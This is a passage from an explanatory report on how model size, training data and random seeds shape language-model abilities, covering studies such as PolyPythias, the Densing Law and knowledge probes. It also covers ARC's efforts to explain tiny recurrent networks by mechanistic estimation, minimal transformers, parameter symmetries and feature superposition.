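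Changing the training data had much the same effect as changing the size. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, replaced the parameters in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs reached about 25% or more. For a model three times as large, 10% was enough to do this. Re-randomising two parts of a trained model is a low-compute substitute for training from scratch, and much of what the models had to relearn was the answer format, so the experiment shows more about when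 an ability appears than about how knowledge grows.

Larger models can be harder to predict. In another experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules. The correct English rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, while the wrong one relies only on word order. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, the three-layer models' scores clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

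### Why one run gets an ability and another doesn't

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. They studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One test prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, so the right next token was 9. Every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to answer it. Some smaller runs never did, and the rest learned it at widely varying times. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

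In a given run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. To find out why, the researchers took the attention weights from the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one. Doing this for the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do most of the rest of the computation, but it wasn't attending to the right tokens. The researchers define each ability by a single prompt, which shows clearly when the ability appears, but an ability defined this way is much narrower than "arithmetic" or "reasoning".

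A simpler task shows why such patterns are slow to learn. The model receives 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits, and the model has to learn which three. Its loss stays flat for long periods, then drops each time attention settles on the right bits for one output. When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the task almost immediately. On these artificial tasks, adding attention heads made learning more efficient, while making each head larger soon stopped helping. This fits the finding that larger language models, which usually have more heads, acquire abilities earlier.

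This also suggests how average loss can be smooth when individual abilities are not. With 16 outputs, one can see every drop in the loss curve. Ordinary text contains a huge number of separate regularities, which models learn at different times, and averaging would hide the individual drops. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast across seeds. Over 80 runs, the training loss formed a single smooth cluster, while the loss on MMLU questions clustered irregularly.

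### Same size, different seed

The Pythia runs also show how much ordinary test scores vary by chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new models at each of the five sizes, using the same settings and training text. With the original models, that makes 50 runs. Each new seed changed both the starting parameters and how the training program shuffled and packed the text.

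On tests where the models did better than guessing, larger models had higher average accuracy, and runs of the same size had similar averages. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training. On the hardest tests, models of every size did about as well as guessing, so size did not predict accuracy.

The runs agreed much less on individual answers. The researchers compared them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, this means that two models with the same size, training recipe and score would choose the same option on only about 62% of questions. Even when their answers match, they may use different internal algorithms.

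These models are small by current standards. The largest similar set van der Wal and colleagues list is ten 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, whose checkpoints are not public. The spread between seeds for a particular ability might shrink in larger models, as it did for the repetition prompt, but the question-forming experiment shows that it can also grow.

### Capability per parameter

Seeds cause little variation compared with a model's release year. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure the change over time with capability density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. Effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. For example, a 2-billion-parameter model that matches a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of three.

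To measure effective size, the researchers trained six small reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a scaling formula to the models' loss on the answers to test questions. Models this small score close to chance, so the researchers used larger open models (those with public parameters) to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to test score. They can then convert any score to a loss, and that loss to an effective size, assuming that the reference model was trained on one trillion tokens.

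They applied this to 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.007 a day, so density doubled every ln 2/0.007 = 99 days, or about 3.3 months. A later estimate is about 3.5 months. At that rate, the smallest model able to match a given reference model would have about one-eleventh as many parameters after a year. In one of their examples, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B about four months later with 35% of the parameters, compared with the 41% predicted by the trend line.

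The rate depends on the tests and the reference models, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Their reference models stop below one billion parameters, so estimating the effective size of a much larger model means extrapolating far beyond them. A high density can also come from more training text rather than a better design. In the worked example of the scaling formula, using ten times as much text lowered the loss as much as using eight times as many parameters. Compared with a reference model trained on the smaller amount of text, the model trained on more text would have a density of about eight without any change to its architecture.

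Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raise the same objection and ask whether the law just reflects more computation going into small models. They also criticise its statistics, though they don't give a full analysis. The law is therefore better evidence that scores at a fixed size have risen quickly than of why or exactly how fast they rose. The rise itself makes it harder to predict behaviour from size, because later models score much higher than 2023 models of the same size.

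### Counting obscure facts

Facts ought to be an exception, because each stored fact needs a minimum number of bits. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested this and tried to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models from their factual knowledge. The paper is a single-author preprint from Pine AI, a company that makes AI assistants. Li posted it in April 2026 and later revised it in response to criticism.

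The test has 1,400 questions, such as what year a particular museum was founded or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. They are split into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 questions each. Six "landmark" models of increasing capability set the tiers, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier three, for example, if the third model gets it right and the second gets it wrong. The last tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. In the revised version, Li leaves out 89 questions with ambiguous names or other defects and scores each model by the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the tiers.

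Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two, but a few were far off. He estimated about 490 billion parameters for a Nemotron model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

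The 90% prediction interval for a model's size extends about threefold in either direction. Doubling the size adds only about five points to the score, so a score eight points off the line changes the size estimate by a factor of three. A model's makers can easily cause a difference that large without changing its size. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. On the fifth tier, the newer model declined to answer 85% of the questions and the older one 15%. A refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer, so the lower score probably reflects a change in when the model answers more than a loss of knowledge.

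For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that inactive experts still store facts. This gap probably exaggerates the difference because, as Sturb and LawrenceC point out, most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range makes any relationship look weaker. In the April version, the typical error in estimated size was a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total.

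Li also tested whether facts per parameter rose over time. If factual scores followed the Densing Law, the scores of models of a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This interval clearly excludes the Densing rate, but it is consistent with either no gain or a slower one. At its upper end, facts per parameter would double about every 14 months. If newer open models also refuse more questions, the measured trend would understate any gain.

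### How far to trust the estimates

The way the questions were chosen makes size a better predictor of the score. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a less capable landmark model answered them correctly and a more capable one didn't. On the remaining questions, greater capability went with more knowledge, at least among the six landmark models. In one check, he leaves a landmark model out of the calibration, but this doesn't undo the selection.

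The estimates for closed models are much less reliable than the trend for open ones. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the April version, which deducted points for wrong answers, and found that its code reset any negative tier score to zero, contradicting its text. Small models guess more, so the reset raised their scores the most and made the line from size to score too flat. On a flatter line, each extra point corresponds to a larger increase in size, which inflated the estimates for the best models. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. With both problems fixed, the 90% band for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved from 3.2–29 trillion parameters to 0.26–8.3 trillion. They regard the new figures as evidence that the method is unreliable, not as a better estimate.

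In his reply, Li said that his AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without any review. He showed that reasonable choices of scoring rule and calibration models could produce estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, and agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His revised range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For Claude Opus 4.8 it is 74 to 753 billion, which he treats as a lower bound because the model so often refuses to answer.

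Sturb and LawrenceC also tested the flat trend over time by repeating the analysis with adjustments for each company and each model family, without the open landmark models, and with and without the reset to zero. In every version, the trend was close to zero and far below the Densing rate. They conclude that the Densing Law fails for obscure facts, which it wasn't meant to cover, and that this doesn't refute it for other abilities.

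### Which scores follow size

Li also collected the scores that companies had published for their open models on four standard tests, and measured how well a model's size predicted its score on each. SimpleQA has short factual questions, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions that need a lot of reasoning, and MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, test both knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | Models | R² with size | Monthly gain at fixed size (points) |
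|---|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 93 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the less a model's size explains its score and the faster scores rise at a fixed size. On GPQA Diamond, models released a year later score about 24 points higher at the same size. Size still predicts scores about as well on SimpleQA, even though Li didn't use landmark models to choose its questions, but this result covers only ten models.

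The difference makes sense, because a better training method can't compress arbitrary facts much, whereas a rule needs few parameters. Once a model has enough parameters, whether it learns the rule depends on its data, its training and sometimes its random seed. Developers can improve the data and training without making the model larger.

Even with facts, size predicts how many a model gets right much better than which ones. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47%. Most texts about a famous bridge include its name, but few include the year it opened.

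## Why can a model with a few hundred parameters resist full explanation?

A model with few parameters can still be hard to explain. ARC's AlgZoo collection contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. When ARC released it in January 2026, the largest model its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest they had studied closely was the 432-parameter network from the start of this report, and they had failed to understand it that well.

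Both models belong to a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In all of them, as in the 432-parameter network, the matrices *A* and *B* update the state with each new input, and *C* turns the final state into a score for each position. They differ only in the number of neurons and the length of the sequence. ARC analysed three of them and built an improved version of each by hand.

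| Neurons | Inputs | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Fully understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% | No |

### What ARC asks of an explanation

For ARC, explaining why a model performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is deduced from the model's structure rather than generalised from its results on sample inputs. Such an estimate can be very poor. Someone who knows only that a network chooses between ten positions might deduce an accuracy of 10%, far below its actual accuracy of 95.3%.

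ARC therefore has two ways to judge an estimate. The easier one to apply is to compare its mean squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on a network this small. One run of the 432-parameter network takes at most 2,880 multiplications, so a thousand runs take under three million, which is trivial for a modern computer, and they give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. Because an estimate for a single network could be close by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to its weights. Training new versions from different random seeds would be a better test, but it would take more computation.

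The other way is surprise accounting, which counts the bits in every check an explanation makes that could have come out differently. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit, and checking that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2^11. Reasoning that would hold for any parameters adds none. If the model's actual accuracy is still surprising given the estimate, that adds more bits.

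ARC calls an explanation a full understanding when the total is no more than the bits of optimisation that training used to select the model. The idea is that training had to arrange a certain number of coincidences to make the model work, and a good explanation shouldn't need more than that. Nobody knows the number of bits exactly, but it can't exceed the number needed to store the weights.

### Ten parameters, worked in full

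The smallest of the three networks reads a number *x* and then a number *y*. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network has to pick the first position when *x* < *y* and the second when *x* > *y*.

ARC begins by rescaling the neurons, which doesn't change the outputs, so that the two weights in *A* become +1 and −1. The rest of the rule then looks like this, where *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are positive:

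neuron 0 = ReLU(−*p* × old neuron 0 + *q* × old neuron 1 + input)

neuron 1 = ReLU(*r* × old neuron 0 − *s* × old neuron 1 − input)

In the trained network, *p* and *s* are at most 1, and *q* and *r* are at least 1. The signs in *C* mean that neuron 0 favours the first position and neuron 1 favours the second. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is therefore

*D* = *v* × neuron 1 − *u* × neuron 0

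for some positive *u* and *v*, and the network picks the second position when *D* is positive.

Suppose *x* is positive. After the first input, neuron 0 holds *x* and neuron 1 holds 0. After the second, neuron 0 holds ReLU(*y* − *px*) and neuron 1 holds ReLU(*rx* − *y*). There are three cases:

- If *y* is less than *px*, only neuron 1 is active, so the network picks the second position. This is right, because *p* is at most 1 and *y* must be less than *x*.
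- If *y* is more than *rx*, only neuron 0 is active, so the network picks the first position. This is right too, because *y* must be more than *x*.
- If *y* is between *px* and *rx*, both neurons are active and *D* = (*up* + *vr*)*x* − (*u* + *v*)*y*.

In the last case, the network is always right only if *up* + *vr* equals *u* + *v*. For example, suppose *u* and *v* are both 1, *p* is 0.8 and *r* is 1.2, so the two sums are equal. For the inputs 1 and 1.1, neuron 0 ends at 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3 and neuron 1 at 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1. Neuron 0 is larger, so the network correctly picks the first position. If *r* were 1.5, neuron 1 would end at 0.4 and the network would pick the wrong one.

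A negative *x* gives three more cases, with *s* in place of *p* and *q* in place of *r*. If we plot *x* against *y*, the six cases are wedges that meet at the origin, and *D* is linear within each wedge. The network is always right in the four wedges where only one neuron is active. In the other two, its accuracy depends on how close the coefficients of *x* and *y* are, and ARC found that they agree to about one part in 2^11.

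This gives the error rate. The network is wrong only when the point (*x*, *y*) falls in one of two thin slivers, one in each wedge, between the line *x* = *y* and the line where *D* is zero. Near the diagonal, a mismatch of one part in 2,048 tilts the line where *D* is zero by 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the network should fail about once in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, pairs. The measured error rate is very close to this. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

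ARC then adds up the surprise:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten parameters and for whether each of the four entries of *B* is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four single-neuron wedges
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, and nothing more needs adding because the estimate is essentially exact. ARC considers it plausible that training also used about 40 bits of optimisation, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the two middle wedges almost equal. The 4 bits in the middle of the list look redundant, because the ratio of the coefficients in a single-neuron wedge is *p*, *q*, *r* or *s*, and the 14 bits already cover how these compare with 1. Removing them would give a total of 36, which wouldn't change the conclusion. The figure for training is weaker, because ARC argues for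 it but doesn't measure it.

The analysis also shows how to repair the network. If *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* are all exactly 1, neuron 0 ends with the value ReLU(*y* − *x*) and neuron 1 with ReLU(*x* − *y*). The two middle wedges disappear, and with equal weights in *C* the network is always right.

### Why checking every region stops working

ARC reached this explanation by brute force, checking every wedge in turn. Each wedge corresponds to a pattern of which neurons are active at which step. Two neurons and two steps allow 2^4 = 16 patterns, of which six occur. Four neurons and three steps allow 4,096. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and ten steps, which allow at most 2^160 patterns, or about 10^48.

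Most of those patterns probably never occur, but the number that do still grows exponentially with depth, which for a recurrent network is the number of steps. The 432-parameter network takes 13,824 bits to store at 32 bits per parameter, so an explanation that used one bit per region would be longer than the stored network if there were more than 13,824 regions. It would also take far more computation than sampling.

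The 32-parameter network is deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept a purely brute-force explanation of it. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The repaired two-neuron network has an exact symmetry. Swapping its two inputs swaps the two neurons and the two scores, so checking half the wedges shows what happens in the other half. Trained weights have such symmetries only approximately, so each one used in an estimate saves work but adds some error. ARC made two estimates for the 32-parameter network, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. ARC says it roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, but is less sure that it reached a full understanding.

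### Five neurons out of sixteen

For the model with 432 parameters, ARC's researchers changed their approach and looked for features, which are quantities that a neuron or group of neurons tracks. They started with neurons 2 and 4, which together hold the largest number so far. We can prove this from the weights if we treat those close to 1, −1 or 0 as exactly those values.

Let *M* be the largest of the inputs so far, or zero if they are all negative. Suppose that at some step neurons 2 and 4 add up to *M*. At the next step, neuron 2 becomes their sum, *M*, and neuron 4 becomes ReLU(*x* − *M*), where *x* is the new input. Since ReLU(*x* − *M*) = max(*x*, *M*) − *M*, the two neurons now add up to max(*x*, *M*), which is the new value of *M*. Both neurons start at zero, so their sum equals *M* at the start and therefore at every later step.

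Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 adds the previous values of neurons 2 and 4 and subtracts the new input, which gives the distance from the new input up to the running maximum. Neuron 6 does the same with neuron 2 alone. Because neuron 2 is one step behind, neuron 6 measures the distance to the largest input other than the second-to-last. Neuron 1 combines all four to measure the distance to the largest input other than the third-to-last.

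ARC calls these leave-one-out maximums. They are useful because the maximum changes only when the largest number is left out, and it is then the second-largest number. With 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, for example, leaving out 0.9 gives 0.5, and leaving out either of the others gives 0.9. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is 99% accurate. It has 22 neurons and, by the same count, 726 parameters.

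ARC found no match between most of the trained network's neurons and those of the hand-built one, so it doesn't claim that the trained network does the same thing in a more compressed form. The 11 neurons it hasn't explained receive 176 of the 256 weights in *B*. Most of them have strong connections to many other neurons, so the explained part of the network is the sparse part.

The approximations are also a problem. Suppose neuron 2 passed on its own value with a weight of 1.02 instead of 1. A maximum stored early in the sequence would be 17% too large eight steps later, which could easily decide the comparison between two inputs of similar size. ARC hasn't worked out the effect of such errors, which matter more for neurons that depend on several others. A rough account of what five neurons do therefore doesn't tell us whether the network should be right 90% or 99% of the time.

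ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine the search for features with the region-by-region method, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of this process. It has posed an open challenge to find any method that matches sampling on this network.

### Attempts since January

In the comments on ARC's post, several readers tried to explain the network. One found that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 are roughly linear functions of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The reader said this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

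Martin Keane got further by finding that the network is 100% accurate if you set every input except the two largest to zero. On these simplified inputs, the pattern of active neurons is quite stable. Once the pattern is fixed, each step is linear, so the steps can be multiplied together into a single matrix. He computed one matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions, instead of having to consider 10^48 patterns. The matrices show that the network behaves differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

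But if the network makes no mistakes on the simplified inputs, its 4.7% error rate on ordinary inputs must come from the eight smaller numbers, which this analysis sets to zero. Someone replied that Keane seemed to be getting close and asked him to turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights rather than just observing them. He posted more analysis but did not estimate the accuracy on ordinary inputs.

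ARC has mostly moved to a different kind of network. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) estimates the average output of an MLP with random, untrained weights. For the first layer, this takes one line of algebra. If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, a neuron's weighted sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ equal to the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The neuron's average value after ReLU is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. In later layers the sums are only approximately normal, so the algorithm also tracks the most important departures from normality and passes them from layer to layer.

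On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. (They often take longer to run, because ARC hasn't optimised the code.) Such a network has 327,680 weights, about 760 times as many as the recurrent network that ARC can't explain. Its size helps because each sum has so many independent random terms that their individual deviations average out. Training removes that advantage by making particular combinations of weights matter. ARC acknowledges that the algorithm relies on random weights and would need some extra guidance to identify which departures from normality matter in a trained network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes some progress on trained MLPs, but only ones with two layers.

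Depth causes difficulty even when the weights are random. In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, opened a public competition to improve on ARC's algorithms. ARC said in the announcement that its methods break down as depth grows, and that such methods for trained networks are challenging "even for tiny models". The first main phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. For the next phase, the organisers halved the depth and made the layers four times as wide, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Submissions for this phase close on 17 October 2026.

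### A transformer that fits on a plane

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, are much more optimistic about explaining a model of similar size. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head, in which each token is a vector of two numbers. It has 250 parameters, assuming its MLP has the usual bias terms.

The model reads sequences made up of the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. After a plus sign, it has to output the most recent even number, and everywhere else any token is allowed. For example, after the sequence 4, 1, +, 4, 6, 9, 5, +, the next token should be 6. After about ten minutes of training on a laptop, the model got almost all of these right.

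Since every vector has two numbers, one can plot each stage of the computation on a plane without losing information. With 12 tokens and 8 positions, only 96 points can enter the attention step. Even numbers, odd numbers and plus signs form separate groups. When the model reaches a plus sign, attention gives even numbers higher scores than odd ones, and later even numbers higher scores than earlier ones. Attention therefore copies information mainly from the most recent even number and adds it to the point for the plus sign. This moves the point into one of six zones, and the model predicts a different even number for each zone.

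Several choices made this account possible. The model moves information between positions only once, whereas ARC's recurrent network overwrites its state ten times and carries any error forward. Its inputs come from a short list, whereas ARC's can be any real numbers. The most important choice was probably to use two-dimensional vectors, which let Mahajne and Moldwin map what the MLP and output layer do by calculating the model's prediction at points all over the plane. With 100 steps along each axis, such a map has 10,000 points, but a map for a state of 16 numbers would need 10^32.

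The account describes the MLP and output layer, which contain 198 of the 250 parameters, only by their outputs. It doesn't explain how their weights produce the zones on the map. Mahajne and Moldwin claim only "near-complete interpretability of the attention and embedding pathway", for one trained model with one random seed. They also say two dimensions wouldn't be enough for more complicated rules.

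Mahajne and Moldwin don't estimate the model's accuracy from its weights, so nobody knows whether their account would pass either of ARC's tests. Part of the estimate is easy. The model sees eight tokens at a time, so if the seven tokens before a plus sign are all odd numbers, it can't see the answer. With the probabilities they used to generate their data, this happens for about one plus sign in 3,000. The harder part is working out how often attention splits between two even numbers and moves the point into the wrong zone. The drawings show that the most recent even number gets the highest score, but estimating this would also require knowing by how much.

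### Is ARC's standard too strict?

Most people would say they understood a clock if they knew what each gear did, even if they couldn't calculate how many seconds it would lose in a year. By that everyday standard, the proof about neurons 2 and 4 helps us understand the network, even if nobody can predict the network's accuracy better than by doing a thousand quick runs.

ARC's standard is also lenient in that it doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation. The algorithm for random MLPs outputs accurate numbers without showing what any neuron is for. ARC accepts this, and describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". By contrast, *Low probability estimation*, an online summary of a talk on ARC's research, suggests that beating sampling could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That definition would leave out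 much of what people want from an explanation.

Nobody has shown that the standard can always be met. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, go further and conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it also has the history of how training set the parameters. They call this bold because it implies that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. If the conjecture is wrong for some trained networks, failing to meet the standard on those networks wouldn't mean that people had missed something they could have understood.

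Even so, having to produce a number makes it harder to mistake a partial explanation for a full one. The leave-one-out explanation is plausible, matches five neurons and works when built by hand. Without ARC's test, it could have passed for an explanation of the whole network, though it covers less than a third of the neurons and doesn't account for the errors.

The case for demanding better results than sampling also depends on what one wants to know. For a network that is wrong 4.7% of the time, sampling gives a good answer with very little computation, so a mechanistic estimate has little practical use. For the ten-parameter network, a thousand random runs would most likely show no errors, but one can calculate both the error rate and the exact inputs where errors occur from the weights. ARC is mainly interested in rare failures like these, and its standard seems about right for them,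 but it is too strict as a test of whether someone understands part of a network.

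## What makes a model with millions of parameters harder still?

At 500 numbers to a page, the network that ARC can't fully explain would fill less than one page, while the 67 million parameters in Bushnaq and colleagues' transformer would fill about 134,000 pages. We would learn very little by reading them in order. A single weight has no meaning without the weights around it, the same weight can contribute to several unrelated features, and parts of a model can together produce effects that none of them produces alone. Small networks have these problems too, but they get worse as a model grows.

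### One weight on its own

We can rescale any ReLU neuron, as ARC did in its recurrent networks, without changing the outputs. If a neuron receives the number 2 through a weight of 3 and passes its value on through a weight of 0.5, its value is 6 and it adds 3 to the next sum. With the first weight doubled and the second halved, its value is 12 and it still adds 3. Any positive factor *c* works, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* × ReLU(*z*), as long as we scale all the neuron's incoming weights together. We therefore can't say whether a weight of 3 is large until we have seen the neuron's other weights. (Many transformers use smoother functions than ReLU, and for those the exchange isn't exact.)

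The order of the neurons doesn't matter either, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly. Sixteen neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and the 3,072 neurons in each MLP of the 67-million-parameter transformer can be ordered in about 10^9,381 ways.

Attention allows even more freedom. To score a pair of positions, an attention head multiplies one position's vector *x* by the query matrix *Q* and the other's vector *y* by the key matrix *K*. It then multiplies the matching entries of the two results and adds them up:

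score = (*xQ*) · (*yK*) = *x* (*QK*ᵀ) *y*ᵀ

The query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, *QK*ᵀ. If each were a single number, a query weight of 6 and a key weight of 2 would give the same scores as 3 and 4. If the head's queries and keys have 64 numbers each, we can multiply *Q* by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and cancel the change in *K*, so 4,096 numbers are free to vary. Models that mark positions by rotating the queries and keys allow fewer changes of this kind. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes the same freedom for the value and output matrices. Swapping whole heads within a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves the model's output unchanged.

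The number of reorderings alone grows quickly. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts 663,552 for an attention layer with only two heads of width four. Each head has 24 orders for its query and key coordinates and 24 for its value coordinates, which makes 24^4 = 331,776 for both heads. Swapping the heads doubles the number.

Researchers can remove most of this ambiguity by choosing a convention for the scale and order of the neurons, or by studying the product *QK*ᵀ instead of either matrix alone. The ambiguity is harder to remove when a network has more neurons than it needs. For example, two neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 5 and −5 cancel on every input. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one could change the output a great deal, which might lead a researcher to conclude that the neuron was important.

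Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied this kind of redundancy in networks with one hidden layer. They found that two networks can compute exactly the same function even when the pattern of which inputs produce similar activations in one is nearly uncorrelated with the pattern in the other. The more spare neurons a network has, the more its activations can vary without affecting the output. They also proved that, under certain conditions, picking the version with the smallest weights resolves the ambiguity. The cancelling pair would then disappear, because the network computes the same thing without it. Training often penalises large weights, but that doesn't guarantee the smallest possible weights.

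### Features that share the same weights

A vector of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, so a model that gave each feature one of these directions could represent at most 768 features at that point in the computation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more features than a vector has numbers by using directions that overlap, which the paper called superposition.

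Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a case with three features in two dimensions. Call the features A, B and C, and give them directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores active features by multiplying each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adding the results. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the stored vector and that feature's direction, then applies ReLU. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5, so a feature with strength 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 before ReLU.

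| Active features | Stored vector | Readings of A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. When two are active, both readings are too low, and the weaker feature's reading can be zero. When all three are equally active, the stored vector is the same as when none are, so no method of reading it could tell the two cases apart.

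How much interference matters depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on half of all inputs. If each is active on 1% of inputs, two or more are active on only about one input in 3,400. Without superposition, the network would have to drop one feature and would be wrong whenever that feature was active, which is on one input in 100. Superposition therefore works well for rare features. It works less well for common ones, which interfere with others more often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions.

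Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff in trained networks. They trained a small network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

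The parameters are hard to interpret because no weight is specific to one feature. In the three-feature example, A raises the first stored number, while B and C lower it. A weight that multiplies this number is therefore involved in processing all three features, and changing it affects how the network handles each of them.

Longer vectors have room for many more overlapping features. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, so a single active feature barely affects readings of the others. If 100 other features are active at equal strength, their effects on one reading typically add up to about 0.36, because positive and negative effects partly cancel. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

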